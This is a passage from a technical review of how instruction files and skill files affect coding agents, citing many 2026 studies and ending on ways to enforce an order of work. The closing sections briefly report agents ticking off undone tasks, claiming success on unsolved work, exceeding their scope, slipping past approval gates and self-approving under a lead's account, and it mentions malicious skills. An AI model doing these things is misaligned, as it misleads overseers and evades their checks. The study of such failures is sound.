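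Each figure for the new tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so developers' files may well help by a few points. The data provide much weaker support for a similar gain from generated files. Files from stronger models did not consistently help the weaker models either, and file length made no clear difference.

### What the agents did with the files

The agents generally followed the instructions, so ignoring them does not explain the lack of improvement. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. They used tools specific to one repository an average of 2.5 times per task when a file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when no file did.

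The agents did extra work to follow the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more of the repository, and took two to four more steps per task on average. GPT-5.2 also used about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. The extra work did not detectably increase the number of tasks solved.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files, many of which contain an overview of the repository, help agents find the right place to work. They counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed. The instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. For GPT-5.1 mini they increased it, because the model searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put it in the context window.

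The researchers suspected that generated files mostly repeat the repository's existing documentation. To test this, they generated the files, deleted the documentation and example code, and reran three of the four pairs. The generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, but it is consistent with the idea that a file helps when its information isn't available elsewhere.

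By the same reasoning, the line about −99 in the survey project would matter most if there were no codebook.

### Why near misses stayed misses

Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026) used newer models and looked more closely at the failures. It covers 288 runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions.

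| Context | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (24 of 45 runs) | 58.8% (30 of 51 runs) |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

The conditions differ by one successful run for Claude Code and by at most three for Codex. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, which left few that a file could have affected. Seventeen tasks are also far too few to reliably detect a ten-point gain, so the table alone is weak evidence that files do nothing.

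The failures are more informative. Khatri examined runs that failed only one to four hidden tests, where one more piece of information might have been enough to pass. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent learned the relevant rule from the source code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked engineering skill, not facts about the project.

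Another 36 runs on these two tasks support that conclusion. Codex failed all 18 of its runs, with or without context. Claude Code failed the second task every time. It passed the token task in two of three runs without context, one of three with AGENTS.md and none of three with the wiki.

The line between skill and knowledge is less clear than this suggests. Somebody could have put "Renew login tokens before they expire" in AGENTS.md, and it would probably have changed what the agent wrote. Khatri tested the projects' existing files and left open whether text written for a particular difficulty would help. The experiment gives reason to doubt that general project descriptions help, but not to doubt a line that someone adds after seeing the agent make a specific mistake.

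### Whether a file saves time and money

Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files raised the cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by about 19%. These increases were statistically significant, unlike the changes in success.

Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the files reduced running time and output tokens. They ran Codex with gpt-5.2-codex on 124 small tasks from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. They did not score correctness, but they read a sample of 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt at the task.

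The 16.6% figure covers only the text the model wrote, and an agent reads far more than it writes. Median input rose by 3.4%, while mean input fell by 9.7%, though the fall was not statistically significant. This difference suggests that the file mainly shortened a few very long runs.

In the experiment by Lulla and colleagues, mean use of new input, cached input and output tokens each fell by between 6% and 20%, so the average run would have cost less at any token prices. A difference in units therefore does not explain why their result conflicts with that of Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich.

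Agent family cannot be the main explanation for the difference between the two experiments. In the ETH study, developers' files increased the number of steps for all four agent-model pairs. Codex with GPT-5.2 had the largest rise in cost with these files, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, yet nearly the same agent and model became faster in the other experiment. Khatri, who suggests that the type of agent may matter, describes the ETH study as one of Claude-family agents, but three of its four pairs used other models.

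Khatri also found that, of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent, which sometimes passed and sometimes failed them. Studies with different agents could therefore disagree about success even if they used the same tasks. This does not help resolve the dispute over cost, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure success.

Random variation is a more plausible explanation for small studies. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent a 12-line file in a single repository. On the harder of two tasks, the agent was 44% slower with the file in a single comparison, but over five runs per condition the median run was 9 to 10% better with it. On the other task it was 27% faster. The Agentic AI Foundation, which published the test, maintains the AGENTS.md format and warns elsewhere that the evidence "is not uniform". Chance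 is a poor explanation for the two larger studies because each found significant effects over more than a hundred tasks.

The specific instructions in the files probably matter more. An instruction to test thoroughly, for example, adds to the cost each time the agent follows it. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

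An instruction can also save work. The AGENTS.md of opshin, one of the repositories Khatri used, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without context, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run. It did so 2.44 times with AGENTS.md and 1.67 times with the wiki, which had the same content here. The average running time fell from about 45 minutes to 34 with either one. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment and calls it exploratory. The effect did not appear with Codex, whose running time and number of tool calls hardly changed between conditions.

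Lulla and colleagues guess instead that a description of the repository saves the agent from exploring. The step counts in the ETH study are evidence against this, but they come from other repositories. Nobody has compared the two sets of files line by line with what the agents did, so the dispute remains open. For someone writing a file, it is safer to estimate how much work each instruction will add or save than to expect the file to save work overall. "Rerun the whole pipeline after every change" will make a long analysis slower, while "try changes on the 1% sample first" should make it faster.

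### Experiments that found gains

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, report that each of seven rule files raised the share of tasks solved by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, from 50.0% without rules to between 56.9% and 63.8%. They used 58 tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, so that a file could raise or lower the success rate. Files drawn at random from GitHub did as well as carefully chosen rules, and the researchers infer that the mere presence of rules makes the agent more careful.

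The evidence that rules improve results in general is weak. All seven files beat the baseline, but no single file did so significantly. Seven wins would happen by chance only once in 128 times if the comparisons were independent, but all seven used the same set of runs without rules. If those runs scored low by chance, every file would look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, three rounds without rules averaged 60.3%. Only two of the seven files beat that figure, and one equalled it. On 35 tasks in a later experiment, the agent scored 65.7% with a set of 18 rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% in runs without rules.

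The researchers in the same study advise writing prohibitions rather than positive instructions. They removed each of the 18 rules in turn. Removing any of three rules clearly hurt results, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". The four rules whose removal helped were all positive instructions, such as "handle edge cases". With 35 tasks, this is at most a hint, and only the refactoring rule had a significant effect on its own. Bug-fixing tasks also favor small changes, so a rule against large ones might not have the same advantage in data analysis.

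*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) provides better evidence of a gain, using files improved through trial and error. In each round, a model invented ten bugs for a repository, tried to fix them using the current guidance, judged the attempts and revised the guidance. Three to five rounds produced a file of at most 3,000 characters. Over four trials on SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the refined one.

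The refined file helped the agent produce a testable fix for more tasks, but the share of fixes that passed stayed at about 59%. Shepard and Albrecht conclude that the guidance led the agent to the right file, an effect that Gloaguen and colleagues did not see. The choice of agent may explain the difference. Shepard and Albrecht used a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and capped its context window at 16,000 tokens, so each wrong turn used up limited context. A current agent with a much larger window needs directions less.

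Better documentation does not by itself improve results. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) optimised descriptions of source code until a model could regenerate working code from them. Across two model families and ten repositories, the descriptions did not help agents resolve more issues when the agents also had the source code. A control condition showed that the evaluation could detect an improvement.

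The largest gain comes from data work. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026), a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions from a benchmark of data tasks. Adding context that the agent had prepared in advance raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points over exploring the data from scratch for each question, though it also took longer. This context was added to every request, much like a project instruction file, though it was not one.

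A plausible reason for the difference from software is that an agent can learn what a program does from its source code, but the meaning of a column of numbers has to be explained separately. For example, nothing in survey.csv shows whether income is monthly or annual. However, the most expensive version of the context took nearly an hour and $9.60 to build, and its size of 162 kilobytes was about five times Codex's default limit for instruction files.

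### Results with newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. The closest thing to a repeat on models from autumn 2026 is a small test in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026). It gave a general one-page rules file to four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. The pooled pass rate on hidden tests was 98.2% without the file and 90.9% with it. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks. The other agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

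The success rate on these tasks was already 98% without a file, so the test could detect harm but not benefit. It does show that a recent model can perform much worse when it follows a rule that does not suit the task. Zhang and colleagues expect general coding advice to lose its value as models improve, but they expect rules about a project's own limits and priorities to remain useful because training cannot supply them. That seems likely, but no experiment has yet tested the same files across several generations of models. In November 2026, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* still described the results on whether files help as mixed.

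### What the tests leave out

Tests check what code does, but instruction files often cover other things. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules on code conventions and quality in 74.4% of the repositories it examined, and rules on the agent's workflow and conduct in 67.3%. An agent can break many of these rules and still pass every test, as with the missing exclusions.csv in the survey example.

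The objection to judging instruction files by these experiments is fair, and the experiments answer only part of it. The figures for uv show that a file can change which tools an agent uses, even when its success rate stays the same. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend files for non-standard practices that the repository does not already document. But neither they, nor Khatri, nor Lulla and colleagues scored code style, security or the order of work. Studies that check whether agents follow each rule, such as that of Voria and colleagues, address some of these, but they do not show whether following the rules leads to better code.

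*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared code quality in open-source repositories before and after they adopted coding agents, using similar repositories without agents as a control. Among projects where an agent was the first AI coding tool, cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in those without AI configuration files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

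The teams chose whether to write such files, so the gap may reflect more careful teams or better models. Only 3.8% of the configured repositories in this group had their first file before the month they adopted agents. Some teams may have added rules because quality was already falling, which would make the files look less useful than they are. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the association as a hypothesis to test. Testing it would require assigning files to projects at random and scoring the code for complexity as well as correctness.

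## Writing and choosing skill files

A procedure that only some tasks need can go in a skill file instead of the project instruction file, but it helps only if the agent notices that it applies and opens the file.

### How an agent loads a skill

Every skill folder contains a file called SKILL.md, which gives a name and a description, followed by instructions. Some folders also hold scripts and reference documents. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skill listings. Of the skills they could download, 60% consisted of SKILL.md alone, and the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

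Suppose the survey from the earlier sections interviewed more older people than a random sample would, and survey.csv has a weight column to correct for this. An invented skill for using the weights could look like this:

```
---
name: weighted-averages
description: Computes population averages from survey.csv with its
  sampling weights. Use for any average or percentage about residents,
  such as mean income by region. Not for counting respondents.
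---
1. Run `python scripts/check_weights.py survey.csv`. If it reports
   missing or negative weights, stop and tell the user.
2. Calculate every average with `scripts/weighted_mean.py`. Do not
   report unweighted averages.
3. Give the number of respondents next to each average.
4. If the script fails, use the formula in references/weights.md and
   tell the user that you did.
```

Save the results where the user asks.
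```

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, describe how harnesses load such a folder in stages, which developers call progressive disclosure. If the user asks for the average income in each region, the stages are:

1. At the start of the session, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt. Nothing else from the folder is in the context window.
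2. The model compares the request with the descriptions. This one mentions mean income by region, so the model calls a tool to open SKILL.md.
3. The harness appends the instructions to the input.
4. The agent runs check_weights.py. The model sees the script's output but does not need to read its code.
5. The agent opens references/weights.md only if the averaging script fails.

Several details of the file are there to prevent particular problems:

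| Part of the skill | Reason |
|---|---|
| "such as mean income by region" | The model chooses from the description alone, so it should contain the words a user would use |
| "Not for counting respondents" | Weights would distort a simple count |
| The two scripts | The agent does not have to write the calculation afresh in each session |
| Step 4 | The agent has another way to finish if the script breaks |
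| "Save the results where the user asks" | A fixed location in the skill could override the user's instructions |
| No mention of −99 | The project instruction file already covers it |

### When the agent opens the wrong skill, or none

If the description said only "Helps with survey statistics", the agent might never open the file, because it can already calculate an average and nothing in the request would suggest it needed help. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks where skills helped most and repeatedly found descriptions specific enough for the agent to match to the task immediately.

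Two skills can also seem to match the same request. The user may have installed a general skill that "calculates averages and totals by group", which fits the request for regional incomes just as well as the weighting skill does. An agent that opens only the general skill will probably report unweighted averages.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, measured this kind of confusion in agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They showed the agents a task and a pool of skills and asked which skills would be useful. In pools of five, 78% of the agents' choices were right when the other skills were random, but only 53% when the others resembled the right one. In pools of 100, the figures were 70% and 44%.

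However, the size of the pool made little difference when the agents carried out the tasks. They succeeded 36% of the time with five skills and 39% with 100. Agents often opened the right skill along with several wrong ones, and a related skill was sometimes good enough. That is less reassuring for the survey, where the general skill would produce a plausible number without an error message.

A user who knows which skill applies can load it explicitly instead of leaving the agent to choose. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, using commands that start with a slash in Claude Code and a dollar sign in Codex.

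Opening the file doesn't guarantee that the model sees all of it, either. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, two agents opened the skill file in 88% and 89% of runs, but the harness showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of any output, so the key rule appeared in about 70% of reads. Harnesses differ in how much they show, so a short file with the important steps near the top is safer.

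### SkillsBench: good skills on tasks that need them

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench by selecting 87 of the 400 tasks that 142 contributors had submitted. The selected tasks cover eight fields, from natural science to office work, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task came with tests and one or more skills.

The skills had to provide expertise for a class of problems, not the answer to one task. Contributors took them from public repositories or their own earlier work, and the reviewers rejected any skill that contained the task's file names, expected outputs or other giveaways. The task descriptions never specified which skill to use.

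Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. These six show the range:

| Harness and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
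| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The average gain of 16.6 points in SkillsBench is probably much larger than a user would get from installing a typical skill. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took skills from the top quarter of a 12-point quality scale. The selected skills averaged 10.1, while public skills in general averaged 6.2. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) adds that agents in ordinary use may have to search a large collection and adapt a skill that only partly fits the task. SkillsBench is better evidence that a good skill can help a lot on a task that calls for one.

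One such task was to use river flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method, including the function calls, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

Even with this selection, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills and found that some skills required a complex procedure where a simple one would do. Others replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself, or made the agent use a tool it could not debug.

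Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but those with four or more gained only 10.1. Tasks with the longest skill texts gained 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for those with the shortest. These comparisons are between different tasks, and the group with the longest texts had only five tasks. Li and colleagues also list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, beyond which the oldest turns dropped out, which would put long skills at a disadvantage. Keeping skills short is reasonable, but these results aren't strong evidence that shortening a particular skill will improve it.

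### Skills that the model writes

In a further test on SkillsBench, models wrote their own skills. One session inspected the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. Success rates were lower than with no skills for all three combinations of agent and model tested, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

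Bad advice was only part of the problem. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skill, so its content cannot have affected those runs. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up time that the agent needed for the task. When agents did follow a generated skill, they could inherit a confident error. One skill wrongly declared that measurements were in millimetres, and the final answer was out by a factor of 1,000. (The tests later accepted that reading as well.)

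The order of work may matter more than who writes the skill. Jiang and colleagues had a model write skills after it had seen records of earlier attempts. On tasks from SkillsBench, the results depended heavily on whether those attempts had succeeded:

| Agent | No skill | Skill from five successful runs | Skill from five failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
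| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |

Jiang and colleagues appear to have tested each skill on the same task that its source runs came from, so some of the gain might not carry over to new tasks. They also found that the run records given to the skill writer need to show which runs succeeded. On another benchmark, skills written from three successes and two failures gave Gemini a success rate of 74.6% when the records had outcome labels and 40.0% when they did not.

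### SWE-Skills-Bench: little effect on software work

Han and colleagues started with skills instead of tasks. They took 98 public skills for software work, paired each with a real GitHub project, and had a model write ten tasks per skill that would exercise its advice. Four combinations of model and harness attempted each task once with the skill and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. (Papers from earlier in 2026 often quote a previous version with 49 skills.)

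The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Han and colleagues classed four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. With 98 skills and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five of the six helpful or harmful labels, so the smaller effects, such as one skill's gain of 3.2 points, could be noise.

The largest effects are more convincing because they went in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a library that reads configuration settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. The agent used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but in half of the runs without the skill it wrote its own substitute, which was usually less complete. A skill on asynchronous Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

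Another skill gave relevant advice that lowered the score. The task required four workflow files in a folder called ci, but a template in the skill put them in a different folder. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 followed the template, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%. In 39 of the 118 pairs where a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, the tests found a missing or misplaced file in the run with the skill.

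The effect of data analysis skills varied widely between agents. A skill for the data library pandas added 32.2 points for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and made almost no difference elsewhere. The effect of a skill for regression with statsmodels ranged from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 26.5. Each of these figures comes from only ten tasks, attempted once per condition, so much of the variation may be due to chance.

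### The web development benchmark and its control

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public skills on 50 web projects, with 1,000 tasks in total. They judged 117 pairs of skills and projects to be a match. They used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 Coder 30B, all well behind the best models of December 2026.

The matched skills lowered the average success rate by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and helped in only 17 to 36% of the pairs. They also raised token use by 72 to 394%. The 394% increase was for DeepSeek, whose runs without skills often failed early and so used few tokens. Yang and Fan put SKILL.md in every prompt instead of letting the agent open it, which made the skills use more tokens than they normally would.

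A skill adds text as well as advice, and either could cause harm. Yang and Fan separated the two by repeating the runs with an irrelevant skill whose length was within 5% of the matched one. If both skills do equal damage, the content of the matched skill is probably not to blame. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, compared with no skill:

| Model | Matched skill | Irrelevant skill | Difference |
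|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

For Sonnet 4 and Qwen, an irrelevant skill did most or all of the same damage, so the extra text seems to have distracted them. Yang and Fan conclude that the content misled the other two models. That is less certain, because the differences are only about one point and Sonnet's average varied by about four points between repeated runs. An irrelevant skill also doesn't test length alone, since advice about the wrong framework can mislead a model too.

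The clearest losses were on tasks that the benchmark classifies as easy, where success fell by 4.0 to 10.7 points. In one example, the agent gave a heading and a button the same text, "Create Blog", and an automated test could not distinguish them. Without the skill, the agent renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. The skill recommended labels that restate the action, so the agent with the skill chose "Create Blog Post" and failed again because the new label still contained the heading's text.

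Yang and Fan also removed parts of the skill in five pairs where it had helped. Lists of things to avoid seemed the most useful part for their length. Example code raised DeepSeek's score by 8.3 points but lowered Sonnet's by 15.3. Five pairs are too few to settle how to write a skill, but example code is worth testing before it is included, especially since it used many tokens.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

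Differences in design probably account for some of the disagreement:

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench | Yang and Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Kept only if skills made a difference | Written to fit each skill | An existing set, with skills matched to it |
| Loading | The agent opens the skill | The user's prompt loads it | In every prompt |
| Average change in points | +16.6 | +0.3 | −1.3 to −4.2 |

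Another explanation is that a skill helps when it supplies a procedure the agent would otherwise omit, and hurts when it repeats or overrides something the agent already does well. If so, the same skill should help some agents and not others, as happened with a skill for the testing tool Vitest in SWE-Skills-Bench. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed Vitest in four of ten tasks without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three agent-model combinations already installed Vitest in nine or ten tasks, and the skill brought them no consistent gain.

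In SkillsBench, agents without skills did about equally well in natural science (42.0%) and software engineering (37.6%), but skills added 28.8 points in science and 11.6 in software. Difficulty alone can't explain that gap, which probably arises because models have had more practice with the procedures of software engineering.

The losses on easy web tasks are weaker support for the explanation, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to improve, so any disturbance will mostly show up as a loss. Other results fit the explanation poorly. On one database project in Yang and Fan's benchmark, the same skill raised Sonnet's success rate by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each, although Qwen had started well below Sonnet. In SkillsBench, the model with the lowest score gained the least, which suggests that an agent also has to be capable enough to carry out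 the procedure.

Jiang and colleagues compared 528 sets of runs on the same task and had a model label how each skill had affected the work. In 65.7% of cases the skill acted as a "procedural anchor", giving the agent a usable order of steps, checklist or sequence of tools. Skills supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases. Environment setup failures fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

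The share for knowledge is probably low partly because the researchers distilled the skills from agents' own runs, which limits how many new facts the skills could contain. A skill written by a survey statistician could add more. The distinction can also be hard to draw. A current model very likely knows the flood-risk method from SkillsBench, but agents did not use it until they were given a skill with instructions to do so.

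The missing-procedure explanation fits most of the results and gives a useful rule for choosing skills. No experiment has yet tested it by measuring what each agent does unaided and then predicting which skills will help. The choice of tasks may explain as much of the difference between the averages as missing procedures do.

### What revising a skill changes

Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test, though they studied edits instead of whole skills. They reconstructed the histories of 3,159 public skills and looked for rules that maintainers had added and that a program could check, such as an instruction to run a particular command. For each rule, they wrote requests to which it applied and gave them to models with either the old or the new version of the skill.

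Across 16 open models, compliance with the added rule rose from about 25% to 66%. Nearly all the gain came from rules that named a command, file or identifier missing from the old version. Those rules raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, compared with 8 points when the old version already contained the name. Compliance started much higher when the name was already there, which left less room for improvement. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

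The gains were smaller when agents did real work. On 80 tasks, four agents followed the new rule 23 percentage points more often when the harness put the skill in the prompt, but 12 points more often when they had to open the skill themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points either way, while the three open models lost most of their benefit in the second case. For the three agents whose work people judged, the share of correct results rose by 10 points.

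These figures apply only to requests that need the rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 25% of later changes to the relevant files needed it. If a rule adds 23 points when it applies and nothing otherwise, the average gain across all those changes is about 6 points.

Deleting a rule reduced compliance with it by 27 to 33 points, but by only 12 points when the rule duplicated another one. So duplicates are a good place to start trimming, although even they may improve compliance.

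Revising a skill had no detectable effect on the total tokens in an agent's run, but loading the skill raised them by 50% on average. In about 20% of rule-model combinations, the revision lengthened the prompt without detectably improving compliance. Among the rules for which this happened often, the models already followed about half and ignored the rest with or without the text. A rule that the agent already follows may be unnecessary, while one that it ignores needs rewriting or a check outside the model.

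### Common defects in public skills

Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, used advice on writing skill files from 29 sources to compile a list of 26 defects. Over 99% of 238 SKILL.md files from popular repositories had at least one, and defects rarely disappeared once introduced. These defects are departures from common advice, such as files of more than 5,000 words or details that belong in a separate document, so the figure does not show that 99% of skills harm an agent's work.

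In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), Wang and colleagues examined 138,133 public files and reported defects that hinder reuse in most of them. These include weak descriptions, overlong instructions, unsafe commands and assumptions about the skill author's computer. For example, a skill that reads data from a folder on the author's laptop will fail on other computers.

The same study cites an analysis of 150,108 skills that found 620 malicious ones, or about 0.4%. An agent may run a skill's scripts with the same file access it has for the rest of its work, so anyone who downloads a skill should read its instructions and scripts before using it.

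### A procedure for writing, trimming and retiring a skill

The evidence above supports the following procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Run the task a few times without a skill and note which steps the agent leaves out or gets wrong. If it reliably does the work well, there is no need for a skill.
2. Correct the agent until it completes the task, and draft the skill from that run. If the agent writes the draft, tell it which attempts succeeded and have someone who knows the method check every factual claim.
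3. Keep the steps that the agent missed, with exact commands where possible. Move long calculations into scripts and rarely needed background into reference files. Leave file locations and other choices that vary between tasks to the user.
4. Write a description that says when to use the skill and when not to. Try it on several requests, including some that should not trigger it, with all the other skills installed. If two skills compete, merge them or make their descriptions more distinct.
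5. After a failure, check whether the agent opened the skill and saw the relevant step before changing the instructions. A better rule will not help if the description was the problem.
6. Test each revision on the case that prompted it and on a few older cases. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents*, use this kind of replay to catch changes that fix one task and break another. They also look for other skills that depend on the changed one or contradict it.
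7. To trim a skill, start with duplicates and steps that the agent performs without being told. Remove them and rerun the same cases. Keep a rule that guards against a rare but serious error, even if those cases never trigger it.
8. Repeat the runs without the skill when the model or harness changes. If the results and the working steps are just as good, uninstall the skill and keep the old version in the project's Git history.

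## Holding the agent to an order of work

A skill file can list steps in order, but the agent may still skip one or do them out of order. That can ruin an analysis even if the agent does each step correctly. In the survey project, for example, plan.md serves no purpose if the agent writes it to match results it has already seen.

### Six ways to keep an agent to an order

The table goes from the weakest means to the strongest.

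| Means | Who enforces it | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt | Nobody; the model decides whether to follow it | A few lines of context | The agent skips, merges or reorders steps |
| Task list that the agent updates | The agent | A short edit after each step | The agent ticks off work it has not done, or forgets the list |
| Reminder at intervals | The harness repeats the plan, but the model decides whether to follow it | The length of the plan, each time | As for a plan in the prompt, though perhaps less often |
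| Hook that runs a check | The harness | Writing the check and waiting for it to run | The check misses a problem, or gives a warning that stops nothing |
| Gate that blocks the next step | A program or a person | Waiting time and a reviewer's attention | The reviewer approves without reading, or the agent gets around the gate |
| Program that calls the model for one step at a time | The program | Writing and maintaining the program | The program enforces a bad plan as strictly as a good one |

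*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) distinguishes among persuasion, which an agent may ignore; detailed advance planning, which it can abandon once it starts building; and controls it cannot edit, which are the strongest of the three. Plans, task lists and reminders are all persuasion. A hook or gate counts as a control of the strongest kind only if the agent cannot change the script, the harness settings or the file that records the approval. Hartman argues for such controls on principle and hypothesizes that they improve the code.

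Instructions in the prompt are sometimes enough to keep an agent within its task. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of tasks. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without a scope statement, but in none when the prompt ended by stating what was allowed and what was out of scope.

A task list works better as a memory aid than as a way to control the agent. In the projects that Abdo and Brom studied, agents used the ticked boxes and the log to resume interrupted work, in one case across eight rounds over fifteen days. But a ticked box does not prove that the agent did the work. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) counted finished files from the Git history because the agent's checklist included files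 it had edited only to update the build. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44%.

With a hook, the harness runs a check, such as the survey's row count, instead of relying on the agent to do it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary unchanged. Some harnesses also run a check when the agent tries to stop.

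Hooks at each stage have shown only a small measured benefit so far. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added hooks that gathered facts about the project before each stage and checked the output after it. Over 128 runs on 32 features, a language model scored the results 0.15 points higher with the hooks on a five-point scale. Between 99.7% and 100% of tests passed, so the pass rate had little room to improve. The hooks also took extra time.

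A gate works only if the agent cannot continue after a refusal. Jarmak contrasts such a gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection but still let the agent take the next step. The approval also has to come from the right person. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

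The strongest means is an ordinary program that decides which step comes next. For the survey, it might look like this:

```
for step in ["plan", "clean", "analyse", "report"]:
    run_agent(instructions[step], tools[step])
    if not checks[step]():
        stop("Check failed after " + step)
    if step == "plan":
        wait_for_approval("plan.md")
```

The agent still chooses its own actions within a step, but it cannot start cleaning early if the planning step's tools don't let it write tables or run scripts.

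Some looping programs are less strict. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a script Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025 that repeatedly sends the same prompt file to Claude Code. In April 2026 Codex added goals with completion conditions that a program can check. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that every loop have a stopping rule with named outcomes, such as success, blocked and exhausted, so that the loop never counts an error as a success. Completion conditions and stopping rules control when the work ends, but the agent still chooses the order of steps unless the program changes the prompt between calls.

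### What a plan in the prompt achieves

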